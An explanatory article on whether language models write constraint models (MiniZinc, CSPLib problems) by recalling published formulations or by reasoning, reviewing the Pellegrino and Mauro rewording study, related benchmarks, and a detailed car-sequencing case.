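# Memorisation versus reasoning in language models on well-known combinatorial problems

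## Textbook constraint problems and how recall could pass for reasoning

Solving a constraint problem means finding values for a set of unknowns that satisfy a list of rules. Timetabling, production scheduling and puzzles such as Sudoku are examples. In constraint programming, a branch of computer science, people write such problems down formally and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the formal writing, at least for textbook problems, but it is less clear how they do it. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, conjecture that a good part of the success comes from formulations in the training data, because the classic problems and their correct formulations are easy to find on the public web. Testing that conjecture requires care about what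 a language model could have memorised.

### A map with three regions

Take a map of Australia and keep only Western Australia, the Northern Territory and South Australia. Each of the three borders the other two. The task is to colour them with three colours so that neighbours differ. The handbook of MiniZinc, a widely used language for writing such problems, opens with the full seven-region map. Cut down to three regions, the program looks like this:

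```
var 1..3: wa;   var 1..3: nt;   var 1..3: sa;
constraint wa != nt;
constraint nt != sa;
constraint wa != sa;
solve satisfy;
```

The top line declares three decision variables, the unknowns whose values the solver has to find. Each variable has the domain 1..3, which is the set of values it may take, and each number stands for a colour. The next three lines are the constraints. Together, these lines form a constraint model, a formal statement of the problem that a solver can run.

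More formally, van Hoeve, in *The alldifferent Constraint*, defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a finite set of variables, a domain for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint is the set of value combinations allowed for the variables it covers. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. The little map has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible colourings, and 6 of them are solutions.

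In the last line of the program, the modeller asks the solver for any solution. The modeller can instead ask it to minimise or maximise an expression, called the objective, which makes the task an optimisation problem. If the printer of the full map has four inks, a colouring that uses all four can satisfy every constraint, but it does not meet a request to use as few inks as possible, because three are enough. The programs for the two tasks differ by one line, and the English descriptions often differ by one word.

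The three constraints in the example together require all three variables to differ, which MiniZinc can express with one constraint, `all_different`. It is a global constraint, which McCreesh and Prosser, in *The “All Different” Constraint*, define as one that can operate on arbitrarily many variables. Beldiceanu and Carlsson list 423 global constraints in their catalogue. Global constraints make models shorter. For example, requiring nine variables to differ takes 36 pairwise constraints or one `all_different`. They also help the solver. If one colour is removed, three mutually adjacent regions have to share two colours. A solver that checks the pairwise constraints one at a time finds no conflict at first, because whatever colour one region has, its neighbour can still take the other. With `all_different`, the solver can consider the three variables together, find only two values for them,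 and stop.

Two correct constraint models of the same problem can look quite different. A modeller might also add the lines `wa = 1` and `nt = 2`. Because the colours are interchangeable, this cuts six equivalent solutions to one, which is called symmetry breaking. Pellegrino and Mauro count symmetry breaking, global constraints and a compact set of variables among the marks of a good constraint model. Such choices are partly free, so if a language model makes the same arbitrary choices as a published constraint model, copying becomes a more likely explanation. However, the choices may also match because they follow a convention that spread for good reasons.

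### Modelling and direct solving

*Constraint Modelling with LLMs Using In-Context Learning* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2024) notes that turning a description into a constraint model still takes significant expertise, both in thinking about the problem and in the syntax of the languages. The IJCAI tutorial *LLMs for Constraint Modeling* (2026) describes this step as a widely recognised bottleneck. Researchers would like language models to take it over. In modelling, the user types a description, the language model writes the program, and a solver finds the solution. In direct solving, the language model has to produce the finished colouring or timetable itself, in text, without a solver.

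A language model can recall either the answer to a textbook problem or the constraint model used to find it. The MiniZinc handbook has an example about baking cakes for a school fete, in which a separate data file lists the amounts of flour, butter and other ingredients. With one pantry, the most profitable plan is two banana cakes and two chocolate cakes. With a better-stocked pantry and the same constraint model, it is three banana cakes and eight chocolate cakes. A language model that remembers only the first plan can answer only for the first pantry. If it remembers the constraint model and has a solver, it can answer for every pantry. Without a solver, it still has to do the whole search, which can be very large because constraint problems are in general NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance.

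A language model that gets a large instance wrong in direct solving may have interpreted the problem correctly but made an error during the search. Modelling doesn't require the language model to search, so a wrong constraint model usually means that it misinterpreted the description or had trouble with the modelling language.

Much of what there is to recall about modelling is in CSPLib, a public library of standard constraint problems such as car sequencing, which concerns the order of cars on an assembly line. Ian Gent and Toby Walsh started it in 1999 so that researchers could compare their methods on more realistic problems than random ones, and it now has 97 problems in 16 categories. The descriptions are deliberately written in ordinary language. Gent and Walsh (2019) recall in *CSPLib* that they had planned to use a formal language until a colleague, Barbara Smith, argued that any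 formal statement, however abstract, might steer people away from the best constraint model. Users therefore have to read the text, work out a good formulation and program it themselves.

Public answers limit CSPLib's value as an exam for language models, though it otherwise seems ideal. Saller and Koehler (2022) mention in *Easy, adaptable and high-quality Modelling with domain-specific Constraint Patterns* that some entries come with example constraint models in MiniZinc or Essence, another modelling language. For these entries, the problem and a worked answer have been on the same public website for years. Gent and Walsh wanted the library to keep growing so that researchers would not over-fit their methods to it, but in 2019 they reported that the latest new problem was already about a year old. When test problems or close equivalents appear in a language model's training data, researchers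 call this contamination. It makes recall possible but does not prove that recall happened. Developers seldom publish the training data of large commercial systems, so outsiders mostly have to infer recall from behaviour.

### What recall could mean

A language model that colours the map of Australia correctly may be repeating a memorised answer. The MiniZinc handbook prints the solver's output for this seven-region map, beginning with wa=3, nt=2 and sa=1, and a model could reproduce those numbers without using any information about which regions touch.

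The model may instead have reproduced a stored formulation, in this case the handbook's program, including its nine border constraints and variable names. A stored formulation is more general than a stored answer, since the same program works for three colours or for ten. But it only fits one map, and would be wrong if Queensland bordered Western Australia.

A language model could also recognise the task as graph colouring, the general problem of giving different labels to things that are linked, and then write one constraint for each border on the map. It would recall the general scheme but take the borders from the text, so the same procedure would work for a map of Brazil.

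Recall in the narrow sense means repeating an answer or a formulation, perhaps with small edits. Recognising a type of problem and adapting its usual formulation is harder to classify, because trained people do this too. Bridge, O’Mahony and O’Sullivan (2012), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Autonomous Constraint Solving*, describe people solving problems by remembering similar ones and modifying the old solutions to fit. Saller and Koehler want modellers to handle common problems in a similar way, by choosing ready-made patterns from a library, combining them, and adding by hand only what is unusual.

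The way a problem is presented also affects how people approach it. Hoffmann, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Approach Constraint Modelling and Solving*, watched thirty people work on constraint problems by hand. In 70% of cases, participants stuck with a representation they already had, either from the problem statement or from their own earlier sketch. Those with a background in computing or constraint programming were more likely to try another.

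Physics teaching offers a closer parallel. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found that novices group problems by surface features, such as whether there is a pendulum, while experts group them by the principle that solves them. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer note in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the study often fail because the result depends heavily on the choice of problems. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts relied mostly on deep structure, but that misleading surface similarity still clearly hurt their judgements.

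It is therefore misleading to treat memorisation and reasoning as opposites, since experts reason with a great deal of memorised knowledge. More important are how general that knowledge is, whether a new problem's structure or only its wording triggers recall, and whether the solver checks that the recalled method fits. A sceptic could reply that recognising and adapting a method still depends on having met the type of problem before, and that real reasoning can only be seen on a problem of no known type. The objection is fair, but rewording a textbook problem cannot settle it, because the reworded problem is still of a known type.

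### Four ways to alter a problem

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by changing part of a familiar problem. They can change its structure (the variables, constraints and objective) or its surface form (the story, names, wording and order of presentation).

In a context swap, the experimenter retells the problem in another setting but keeps its structure. The three-region map becomes three one-hour talks to schedule in a single conference room with three free hours, where no two talks may share an hour. Talks replace regions, hours replace colours, and there are still six solutions. Some papers call this a disguise or a costume, and Pellegrino and Mauro call it context modification.

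Obfuscation removes the meaning from the names and changes nothing else. In the program above, `wa`, `nt` and `sa` would become `v1`, `v2` and `v3`, and any comment that mentions Australia would be deleted. A solver treats the two versions alike. Obfuscation is cleaner than a context swap because a script can do it mechanically and it adds no new story with its own associations. A story about scheduling talks, for example, may lead a reader to think about which speakers prefer the morning.

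A distractor is an extra sentence that may be plainly irrelevant ("The printer also sells postcards") or misleading about the objective ("The publisher loves colourful maps"). A misleading distractor leaves the problem unchanged if a careful reader would ignore it. But if that reader could take it as a request for as many colours as possible, the experimenter has arguably written a different problem, and a language model that adds this objective has not obviously made a mistake.

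An inverted variant keeps most of the familiar wording but reverses a rule or the objective. For example, neighbouring regions must now have the *same* colour. The three-region map then has three solutions, one for each colour, and the handbook's answer of 3, 2, 1 breaks every constraint.

### What each account predicts

| How the language model gets the original right | Structure kept, surface form changed | Surface form kept, structure changed |
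|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Fails, unless it spots the match and translates the answer | Gives the old answer, now wrong |
| Stored formulation | Fails, unless it spots the match and renames the parts | Writes the old constraint model and misses the change |
| Recognition and adaptation | Succeeds if structure is the cue, fails if wording is | Succeeds if it checks the fit, otherwise slips back to the old formulation |
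| Working the formulation out from the text | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The right-hand column is more informative because the kind of error there helps distinguish recall from confusion. A language model that relies on a stored answer should give the correct answer to the original problem, while one that was merely confused by the edited text would make all sorts of mistakes.

Results in the left-hand column are harder to interpret. Success on a context swap is evidence against the crudest kind of copying, but the model could have either recognised the problem or worked it out from scratch. Failure might mean that the model needed the familiar words as a cue, or only that the new text is longer or vaguer. One way to tell is to reword an obscure problem in the same manner. If the model relies on recall, rewording should hurt its performance more on famous problems than on obscure ones, whereas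 clumsy wording should hurt it on both. Some of the rows would still be difficult to tell apart, because careless adaptation and a stored formulation can produce the same wrong program.

These predictions for the left-hand column all assume that the retelling leaves the problem's structure unchanged. Pellegrino and Mauro aimed for retellings in which a valid constraint model of either version would also be valid for the other, but they concede that they cannot guarantee this. For small problems, one can check by matching the variables and values of the two versions and testing whether every solution to each is also a solution to the other. The map and the three talks pass this check. But if the retelling omitted the fact that there is only one room, talks could share an hour, and all 27 timetables would be acceptable. An examiner who marked a language model down for leaving out the constraint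 would then be penalising a correct reading of the text.

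## CSPLib problems reworded: the Pellegrino and Mauro study

Language models can write correct constraint models for most published textbook problems, at least when they get several attempts. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) reports up to 91% accuracy on 164 problems. Its test set was developed from CP-Bench, an earlier collection of 101 problems, of which the best set-up solved 71. In that set-up, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ten programs for each problem. A script picked one that gave the most common solution, and the model then checked and revised it.

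The two scores are hard to compare because the second test used newer language models and the researchers had corrected some of the problems, where the description was incomplete or the reference program was too strict. They also added data sets for 23 problems and kept them hidden from the language model, so a program had to work for numbers it was not written for. Accuracy was significantly lower on the strictest version of this test.

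CP-Bench contains 25 problems from CSPLib, 42 from Håkan Kjellerstrand's large online collection of constraint models, 16 from the examples of a programming library and 18 from a modelling course. A language model could have been trained on almost any of them, along with a worked answer. Pellegrino and Mauro point out that CP-Bench includes no check for contamination.

*Text2Model* (Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,318 problems from public collections, and the best methods solved 956 (73%). Only 11 of the problems came from CSPLib. No method solved more than 5 of those, although up to 10 of the 11 programs ran. Answers to these problems have been online for years, so the poor result suggests that fame alone doesn't make a problem easy. However, GPT-5.2 didn't see the published text, because the researchers had rewritten the descriptions in a standard format without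 specific names and numbers.

Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, got much better results on 100 problems, drawn mainly from CSPLib and the example collection of another modelling library. In their system, several copies of a language model write programs, others write checks for the solutions, and others choose the final program. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 86.3% of the problems. They had also filled gaps in the problem descriptions and removed constraints from the reference programs that the descriptions didn't imply. Both 2026 studies compare ways of prompting a language model, which can't separate recall from reasoning because better prompting could help with either.

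### Two earlier warnings

The same two researchers, Song and Cohen, had already tried to account for memorisation in an earlier benchmark, CPEVAL. In *Do LLMs Understand Constraint Programming?* (2025), they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write six paraphrases of each of 30 CSPLib problems, three in precise language and three in a chatty style. They did not test Claude models, since paraphrases by Claude might give them an advantage.

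Scores for MiniZinc programs fell, mostly by small amounts. DeepSeek-R1 went from 80% on the originals to 74% on the paraphrases, DeepSeek-V3 from 70% to 58%, and GPT-4o from 66% to 65%. No language model lost more than 12 percentage points. With only 30 originals, each problem is worth more than three points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Song and Cohen also asked for programs in PyCSP3, a Python modelling library. They had chosen only problems for which CSPLib has a MiniZinc program, so if the language models were copying those programs, paraphrasing the problems should lower their scores more in MiniZinc than in PyCSP3. DeepSeek-V3's results fit this prediction, with a loss of 12 points in MiniZinc and a gain of one in PyCSP3. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, losing one point in MiniZinc and seven in PyCSP3.

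Small losses are not strong evidence against recall either. A paraphrase of the n-queens puzzle, which asks for queens to be placed on a chessboard so that none can attack another, still mentions queens and a chessboard, so a language model that has memorised the puzzle can easily identify it. Making the puzzle harder to identify requires changing the story as well as the wording.

The other warning concerns how researchers judge whether a program is correct. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that would solve scheduling tasks, travel plans and logic-grid puzzles. Sometimes the language model worked out an answer in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it, with no constraints or search. The researchers labelled 160 reasoning chains by hand.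 Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's chains and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. In many of the others, the language model was trying to solve the puzzle itself.

With this kind of hard-coding, the language model works out the answer when given the problem rather than recalling it from training. The program would still pass a benchmark that checks only one printed solution, so detecting the hard-coding requires reading the code or running it on new data.

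### Ten library problems and a Sudoku

Pellegrino and Mauro took the first ten problems in CSPLib, added Sudoku as a familiar example, and wrote two new versions of each. The first changed the context, for example by turning golfers into researchers. The second kept the new context and added a distractor. They gave the original and both new versions of each problem to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and read the code of the 99 resulting programs.

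Each language model got the same instructions, no worked examples and a single attempt at a MiniZinc program. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 so that others could reproduce the results, and excluded GPT-5 because it doesn't allow that setting. The results may still be hard to reproduce, because Song and Cohen found that GPT-4o's output varied even at temperature 0. They took five samples for each original problem to average out the differences. A single sample can't show whether a model failed by chance or would usually fail.

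Allowing only one attempt also affects whether a program runs. In the CP-SynC experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next solved 47.7% of the problems with one attempt and 69% with up to four repairs. A user could therefore fix many of the failures in a one-attempt test by sending the error message back to the model.

Pellegrino and Mauro scored each program by hand on two criteria. A program was "correct" if it clearly tried to solve the intended problem, even if it expressed some constraints wrongly, and "run" if it was correct and also executed in MiniZinc with at most minor repairs, such as adding a missing import. The first criterion leaves a lot to the scorer's judgement, because a badly expressed constraint is acceptable but a missing one is not, and the two can be hard to tell apart. The second doesn't require comparing the solver's output with a known solution.

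### Asking for the second half of the text

Pellegrino and Mauro used a completion probe to estimate which problems each language model had already seen. They gave the model the first half of a published problem description and asked for the rest. They treated a continuation that resembled the original in its objective, phrasing and main ideas as a sign of contamination. Claude 4 produced five such continuations, GPT-4 four and DeepSeek-R1 six. All three models produced them for Sudoku, car sequencing, the Golomb ruler and the social golfers problem.

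The similarity ratings depend a lot on the judge. In the social golfers problem, for example, 32 people play every week in groups of four and want a schedule that lasts as many weeks as possible without any two golfers meeting more than once. Claude 4's continuation required every pair to play together *exactly* once and left out the goal of maximising the number of weeks. Pellegrino and Mauro still judged it very similar to the original.

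However, it is a different problem, and it is impossible for 32 golfers because each has 31 others to meet, three a week, and 31 is not a multiple of three. The researchers were stricter with GPT-4's continuation of the perfect square problem, which is about packing smaller squares into a large one without gaps. They rejected the continuation because it didn't mention that the smaller squares must all have different sizes. Each decision is defensible on its own, but it is hard to justify both by the same standard.

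A model could also score a hit by guessing well, since half a description may reveal enough to infer the rest. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect something like this in DeepSeek-R1's continuation for vessel loading, a problem about placing cargo on a ship, because the text was generic. A useful control would have been to cut some newly written problems in half and measure how often the continuations matched by chance.

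A language model that fails the probe may still have been trained on the problem, because the probe tests memory of the English description. The training data may have included the standard program many times without the model memorising how CSPLib introduces the problem.

### The totals

The table gives the number of language models, out of three, that passed the probe or wrote a correct program.

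| Problem | Change of story | Probe hits | Original | Context swap | Swap and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | digits to queens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Car sequencing | cars to knapsacks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Template design | printed boxes to advertising panels | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Quasigroup existence | table of symbols to delivery drones | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Secret shopper | shop workers to police officers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
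| Low autocorrelation sequences | string of +1s and −1s to a rhythm | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Golomb ruler | marks on a ruler to signal beacons | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All-interval series | musical notes to DNA | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vessel loading | cargo to paintings | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Perfect square | squares to areas of a park | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Social golfers | golfers to researchers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15 of 33** | **30 of 33** | **22 of 33** | **10 of 33** |

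Claude 4 was correct on all 11 original problems, DeepSeek-R1 on 10 and GPT-4 on 9. After the context swap, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were each correct on 8 and GPT-4 on 6. When a distractor was also added, DeepSeek-R1 was correct on 5, GPT-4 on 3 and Claude 4 on 2.

The swap thus reduced the number of correct programs from 30 to 22, and 5 of the 8 losses were in two problems, car sequencing and the secret shopper. Adding the distractor reduced the number by another 12, to 10. Pellegrino and Mauro write in their abstract that performance drops sharply under variation in context and language, and most of that drop comes from the distractors.

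Pellegrino and Mauro's text doesn't always match their results table. They describe the probe hits as four, five and six out of ten, but those counts include Sudoku, so the total is eleven. Without Sudoku, the counts would be three, four and five out of ten. They also report that slightly fewer programs ran after the swap, with Claude 4 unaffected. In the table, Claude 4 improves from 6 to 7, DeepSeek-R1 stays at 6, and only GPT-4 declines, from 4 to 2.

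### What went wrong in particular problems

A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, placed so that the distance between any two marks is different from the distance between any other two. The task is to make the ruler as short as possible. With marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6, the six distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so this ruler works. In the retelling, the marks became signal beacons along a path. GPT-4 then required only the distances between *neighbouring* beacons to differ. In MiniZinc, the right constraint and one with GPT-4's mistake could look like this:

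```
constraint all_different([a[j] - a[i] | i, j in 1..m where i < j]);
constraint all_different([a[i+1] - a[i] | i in 1..m-1]);
```

The second line allows marks at 0, 1, 3 and 6, where the consecutive gaps are 1, 2 and 3. But the distances from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 6 are equal, so the ruler is invalid. It has the same length as the best valid ruler, so a test that compared only lengths would miss the mistake. With five marks, the faulty program would report a length of 10, while the shortest valid Golomb ruler has length 11.

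GPT-4 had completed the published description and solved the original problem correctly. It may have failed on the beacons version because it needed the word "ruler" to find the right formulation. Another, less interesting possibility is that it misunderstood the wording. In ordinary English, "the distances between the beacons" can easily mean the gaps between neighbours, so a retelling has to make very clear that every pair counts.

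DeepSeek-R1 solved the beacon version and identified it in its explanation as the Golomb ruler problem. It apparently matched the reworded problem to the known one and reused the known formulation, so this success is hardly evidence against memorisation.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both made errors on the social golfers problem even in its original wording. They left out the objective and wrote programs that look for any valid schedule, not the longest one. They did the same for the retelling about researchers. Constraint programmers often fix the number of weeks in advance and ask only for a valid schedule. If the models had learned the problem in that form, they may have reproduced it and overlooked the objective they were given. Recall would then have caused a mistake on the original problem, which cannot be detected by comparing originals with retellings.

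Other details of the golfer programs are mixed evidence of memorisation. DeepSeek-R1 used symmetry breaking only for the original, which fits the idea that it was borrowing from a published program. GPT-4 broke symmetries in both versions but used a global constraint for this only in the retelling, so its more polished program was for the unfamiliar story.

In the secret shopper problem, shoppers visit workers in different shops, and each worker must receive four visits, each from a different shopper. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 handled the original, while GPT-4 omitted the requirement for different visitors. When the problem was reworded to be about police officers, all three omitted it. None of the three had passed the completion probe for this problem, so there is little reason to think that the rewording stopped them from recalling a memorised text.

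Pellegrino and Mauro offer a better explanation. Besides changing the story, they removed some redundant numerical details that had probably helped the language models get the constraint right. This problem should therefore be treated as very weak evidence of recall.

The all-interval series is almost the reverse case. The task is to order the twelve notes of the scale so that the steps between neighbours include every size from 1 to 11 semitones. If the notes are numbered from 0 to 11, one solution is 0, 11, 1, 10, 2, 9, 3, 8, 4, 7, 5, 6, where the steps are 11, 10, 9 and so on down to 1. None of the three language models completed the published description, but all three wrote correct programs for the notes version, the DNA version and the DNA version with a distractor.

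Pellegrino and Mauro think the detailed description and its explicit mathematics made the task easy. The language models may also have learned the problem without memorising its text. Results were less consistent for whether the programs ran. All three ran for the original and with the distractor, but only Claude 4's ran after the plain context swap. Adding a distracting sentence is unlikely to have fixed the other two, so this looks like noise from single attempts.

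### Did the memorised problems suffer more?

The completion probe is a rough check of whether the context swap lowered performance more on memorised problems, as it would if the models relied on recall. The table groups the 30 cases in which a language model solved the original problem by whether that model had also completed the description.

| Result of the probe | Original correct | Still correct after the swap |
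|---|---|---|
| Hit | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Miss | 17 | 13 (76%) |

The difference is tiny, though it is in the direction we would expect if the models were relying on recall. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the 30 cases are independent, but they are not, because the same eleven problems recur across the language models.

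Car sequencing alone accounts for the difference. It was a hit for all three language models, and all three failed when the story changed from cars to knapsacks. Without it, 9 of 10 hits survived the change of story, a better rate than for the misses. The case for recall in this part of the study therefore depends heavily on whether the knapsack story is a fair retelling of car sequencing. Sudoku, the most famous problem, survived the change in every case.

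Pellegrino and Mauro also expected contamination to improve the programs for the original problems, but the results give this little support. When the probe was a hit, 13 of 15 original programs were correct and 8 ran, compared with 17 of 18 correct and 8 that ran when it was a miss. The original problems were too easy, at least by the "correct" criterion, to leave much room for a difference.

Recall may still have played a part. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed with only eleven problems, especially if the probe often misclassifies them. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they can't reach definitive conclusions about memorisation versus reasoning.

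### Distractors and the familiar answer

The distractors had by far the largest effect, but it is doubtful that they test recall. A language model that recognises a problem and reproduces a memorised formulation will ignore the extra sentence and get the right answer. A model that builds its program from the text is more likely to fail, because it may try to use the extra sentence too.

In the version of the Golomb ruler problem with a distractor, the beacons had different ranges and costs. Claude 4 and GPT-4 added a constraint about costs, while DeepSeek-R1 again referred to the Golomb ruler and kept its earlier, correct formulation. Remembering the standard problem apparently helped it ignore the distractor. However, recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4 had recognised the Sudoku behind the queens but still went wrong once the word "maximise" appeared.

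Pellegrino and Mauro added distractors only to problems whose context they had already changed, so their results can't show whether a familiar story helps language models ignore distractors. It would have been useful to add them to the original stories as well. If a model ignored talk of costs when the text was about a ruler but not when it was about beacons, that would suggest it relies on the familiar formulation.

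Some of the distractors are also reasonable instructions. In the reworded social golfers problem, the golfers become scientists, and their coordinator wants teams to be as interdisciplinary as possible, ideally with one person from each of four research areas. All three language models added a constraint for this and lost the mark. Making it a strict rule does change the problem. Without the rule, the schedule can last at most ten weeks, because each person has 31 others to meet and meets three a week. With the rule, the limit is eight weeks, because each person has only eight colleagues in any other area and must work with one of them every week. But the coordinator would probably object if a modeller ignored the request completely.

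The template design problem is to find the fewest printing templates that can meet an order. The reworded version adds that some arrangements might not be feasible because of misaligned cutting. Claude 4 and GPT-4 invented constraints to account for this. DeepSeek-R1's output noted that the text gave no specific constraints, and it added none. In this case its answer does seem to reflect a more careful reading, though in practice the best response might be to ask the printer which arrangements fail.

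In the perfect square problem, the distractor was a request to leave as little of the park unused as possible, and all three language models turned the task into an optimisation problem. Pellegrino and Mauro counted this as incorrect. But a perfect placement leaves no unused area, so minimising that area need not change the set of solutions, provided the other constraints remain. A benchmark that checked only the solutions might well have accepted these programs.

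The reworded vessel loading problem replaced the cargo with paintings in a gallery and added a distractor, the curators' wish to maximise the paintings' aesthetic impact. GPT-4 included this as a goal. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 ignored it, but both wrote incorrect programs with a reserved area that the description never mentioned.

### Do formulas protect against distraction?

Pellegrino and Mauro conclude that explicit mathematics makes language models much harder to distract. The evidence looks strong at first. With a distractor, the models got 8 of 9 programs right on the three problems with notably formal statements (quasigroup existence, low autocorrelation sequences and the all-interval series). On the other eight problems they got 2 of 24 right, both written by DeepSeek-R1.

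However, two of the three distractors could hardly have misled a model. The quasigroup problem asks for a square table that has every symbol once in each row and column and satisfies some algebraic conditions. In the reworded version, each row was a drone and each column a delivery zone, and the distractor mentioned a need for balanced workloads. The workloads were already balanced because every drone visits every zone exactly once.

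The all-interval series was a similar case. The added request was for the laboratory to avoid large jumps between consecutive samples, but every solution must contain one jump of each size from 1 to 11. The largest jump is always 11 and the total always 66, so no solution meets the request better than another. A language model that reasoned correctly from the constraints would have good reason to ignore the request, with or without a formula.

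The remaining problem, low autocorrelation, asks for a sequence of +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible, and the description gives an exact formula for the quantity to minimise. In the musical version, the distractor was an instruction to the composer to take account of how consecutive beats of the same type reinforce each other. This was the only case where the distractor could clearly change the answer. Of the three language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 kept to the formula, while Claude 4 added a rule that balanced the two kinds of beat, and its program was wrong.

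The wording of the distractors may also have mattered. Those for Sudoku, car sequencing, vessel loading and the perfect square explicitly asked to maximise or minimise something, and none of the 12 resulting programs was correct. The distractors that Pellegrino and Mauro describe for the three formula problems contain no such request. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the language models produced only 2 correct programs out of 12 on the four remaining problems. But formulas, harmless distractors and the absence of words like "maximise" occurred together in this study. Separating their effects would require testing the same problem with and without its formula while keeping the distractor fixed.

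A formula plausibly helps because it leaves less room for interpretation, which would be an effect of clear writing with no obvious connection to memorisation. But a formula may also identify the original problem. Low autocorrelation, for example, is still recognisable from its sum of products even when the problem is retold as a story about drums. If so, keeping the formula in the reworded version partly defeats the purpose of changing the context.

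### Repeating the experiment

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the study with the language models of 2026. GPT-5.2 solved five of 11 CSPLib problems correctly in Text2Model, but that test has no matching retellings, so it can't show whether changing the story affects the results. It remains open whether newer models would still fail when the stories are changed in the same ways, or whether the failures were specific to the three systems in the study, which have since been replaced.

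*MPMMine* (Stachowiak and Pawlak, 2026) now offers better material for a rerun. It contains 362 English descriptions of 20 problems, including five from the Pellegrino and Mauro study: car sequencing, template design, low autocorrelation sequences, the Golomb ruler and vessel loading. Each of these five has at least 19 descriptions, so one awkward sentence would affect the results less than it does with a single retelling. The collection also includes large numbers of valid and invalid solutions and a checking program for every constraint model. Researchers could use these to automate much of the scoring that Pellegrino and Mauro had to do by eye, though they would still need to write the changes of story themselves and check that each one preserves the problem.

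## Car sequencing retold as knapsack assembly

Car sequencing gave the strongest hint of recall in the Pellegrino and Mauro study. All three language models solved the problem in its original form but failed when it was retold as knapsack assembly. The retelling may omit part of the problem, but the published car version also has a gap, so the models' success on the original needs explaining as much as their failure on the retelling.

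### The constraint model

A car factory offers options such as sunroofs and air conditioning, and each option has its own station on the assembly line. A station falls behind if too many cars in quick succession need its option, so the factory has to choose the order of the cars carefully.

Cars that need exactly the same options form a class, as in *Instance Space Analysis for the Car Sequencing Problem* (2020). The line has n slots, one per car. The factory has orders for d_k cars of class k, and these demands add up to n. For each class k and option o, r(k, o) is 1 if the cars need the option and 0 if they don't. The capacity of an option consists of two numbers: at most p_o of any q_o consecutive cars may need it. The unknowns are x_1 to x_n, where x_i is the class of the car in slot i. They must satisfy two families of constraints:

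```
Demand, for each class k:
    (number of slots i with x_i = k)  =  d_k

Capacity, for each option o and each s from 1 to n − q_o + 1:
    r(x_s, o) + r(x_{s+1}, o) + ... + r(x_{s+q_o−1}, o)  ≤  p_o
```

The demand constraints ensure that customers get the cars they ordered. The capacity constraints cover every block of q_o neighbouring slots, including overlapping blocks. CSPLib's *Car Sequencing*, a version in the Essence language, has only these two families of constraints and no objective, so any sequence of cars that satisfies them is a solution. Finding one can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete.

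Suppose the factory has to build four cars, two with a sunroof (A) and two without (B), and the sunroof station can handle at most one of any two consecutive cars. Two As and two Bs have six possible orders. Three of them break the limit by putting the As next to each other, which leaves ABAB, ABBA and BABA.

If a modeller replaces the two separate demands with one overall demand for four cars, the program accepts eight sequences: the three correct ones and ABBB, BABB, BBAB, BBBA and BBBB. The last five have too few sunroofs. A solver that stops at its first solution might still return ABAB, so a test that checks only one solution could miss the mistake.

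The same thing can happen less obviously on a larger instance. CSPLib's *prob001* gives an example with ten cars, five options and six classes, numbered 0 to 5, and a valid sequence. The first car in that sequence is the only one of class 0 and needs the first, third and fourth options. Cars of class 4 need only the first and third. If the factory builds a class 4 car in the first slot instead, no station has more work than before and the total is still ten. A program that checks only total demand would accept this sequence, even though the class 0 car that a customer ordered is never built.

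### Forty years of published solutions

Barbara Smith, the colleague who had argued against formal problem statements in CSPLib, proposed car sequencing for the library. Smith's first reference in *prob001* is a 1986 paper by Parrello, Kabat and Wos, who treated the problem as job-shop scheduling for automated reasoning. The ten-car example comes from a 1988 paper by Dincbas, Simonis and Van Hentenryck, who solved the problem with constraint logic programming, a forerunner of today's modelling languages.

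Programs for car sequencing are easy to find. CSPLib has one in MiniZinc, the language that Pellegrino and Mauro asked for. Kjellerstrand notes in *Car sequencing in MiniZinc* that it is based on an older program in OPL, another modelling language. Kjellerstrand's *Car sequencing in Comet* is based on the same OPL program, so the same formulation exists in at least three languages.

Lecoutre and Roussel's *XCSP3 Competition 2018 Proceedings* and the *Proceedings of the 2022 XCSP3 Competition* both reprint CSPLib's description of car sequencing next to a program. The problem is also a worked example in SAS's *The Constraint Programming Solver*, and the open-source solver Gecode includes *car-sequencing.cpp*. Training data drawn from the public web very probably contains both the text and the formulation many times, which is consistent with the three hits on the completion probe.

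### What the language models wrote

All three language models gave each class its own demand when given the car text, but wrote a single demand for all types of knapsack together when given the knapsack text. This single demand is the mistake in the four-car example.

Pellegrino and Mauro also report that none of the language models produced a valid schedule for either knapsack version, with or without the distractor. They don't say whether the programs lacked a sequence or put the wrong constraints on it. In both knapsack versions, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also expressed capacity as a percentage, which neither had done for cars.

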